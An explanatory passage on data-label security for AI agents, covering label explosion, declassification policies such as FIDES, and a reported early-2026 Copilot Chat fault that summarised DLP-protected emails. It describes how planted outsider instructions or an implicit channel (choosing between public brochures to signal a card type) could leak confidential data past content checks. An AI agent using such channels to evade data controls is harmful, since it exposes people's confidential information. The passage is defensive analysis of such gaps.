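Because a join never lowers a label, labels tend to rise over time. Suppose 5% of a company's files are confidential and an assistant reads 20 randomly chosen files to answer a question. The chance that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 50 files, it is 92%. Lists of permitted readers shrink in the same way, until nobody is allowed to read the result.

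*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the end state in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Staff who can't send ordinary work to clients will probably start lowering labels by habit, and administrators will learn little from the reasons staff must give for doing so.

Hiding data in variables slows the spread, because the planner's label doesn't rise until the planner opens a variable. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that works out which inputs influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, which would let the thank-you message in the example be sent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes softer labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each input. But estimates bring back false negatives. The card number, which is the detail the employer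 most wants to protect, is a tiny part of a long client note, so a summary that contains it could still score low.

### Exceptions that release data

A company has to release some confidential data, such as the invoices it sends to clients. Deliberately lowering a label to allow this is usually called declassification. FIDES allows a policy to release answers of limited size, such as a yes or no, which contains at most one bit. The policy also has to limit the number of answers, since enough of them can reveal a whole card number.

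A more common exception depends on who made the decision. Kolluri and colleagues' policy for tools that send data allows a message if all recipients are cleared to read it, or if no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it. The second condition assumes that the user knows what they are doing. It stops an outsider's planted instruction, but not a careless employee who asks the agent to email the Heron note to a private account. To prevent such leaks, the employer would have to require the first condition for every message.

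FIDES also tracks only direct flows. An agent could read the confidential note and then send an outsider one of two brochures, depending on whether the card is a Visa. Both brochures are public, so the check on the message's content passes, but a recipient who knows which brochure signals a Visa learns whether the card is one. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every public action after an agent has read anything confidential.

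### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Labels and rules protect data only if the software applies them correctly. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even though companies had set up DLP rules to exclude them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers noticed the problem on 21 January. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seemed unaffected.

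Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because Copilot was drawing on emails that the user had written. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that a notice about the fault on an NHS England IT support dashboard said the emails had stayed with their authors and no patient data had been exposed. The known harm is therefore small, but for some weeks Copilot processed emails that the companies had decided an AI system shouldn't process at all.

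By 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected systems. TechInformed found that the public incident records didn't show when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

Unaltered text got past the rule. After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. A sent email normally leaves a copy in Sent Items, so running this simple test before release would probably have shown that the rule didn't work there.
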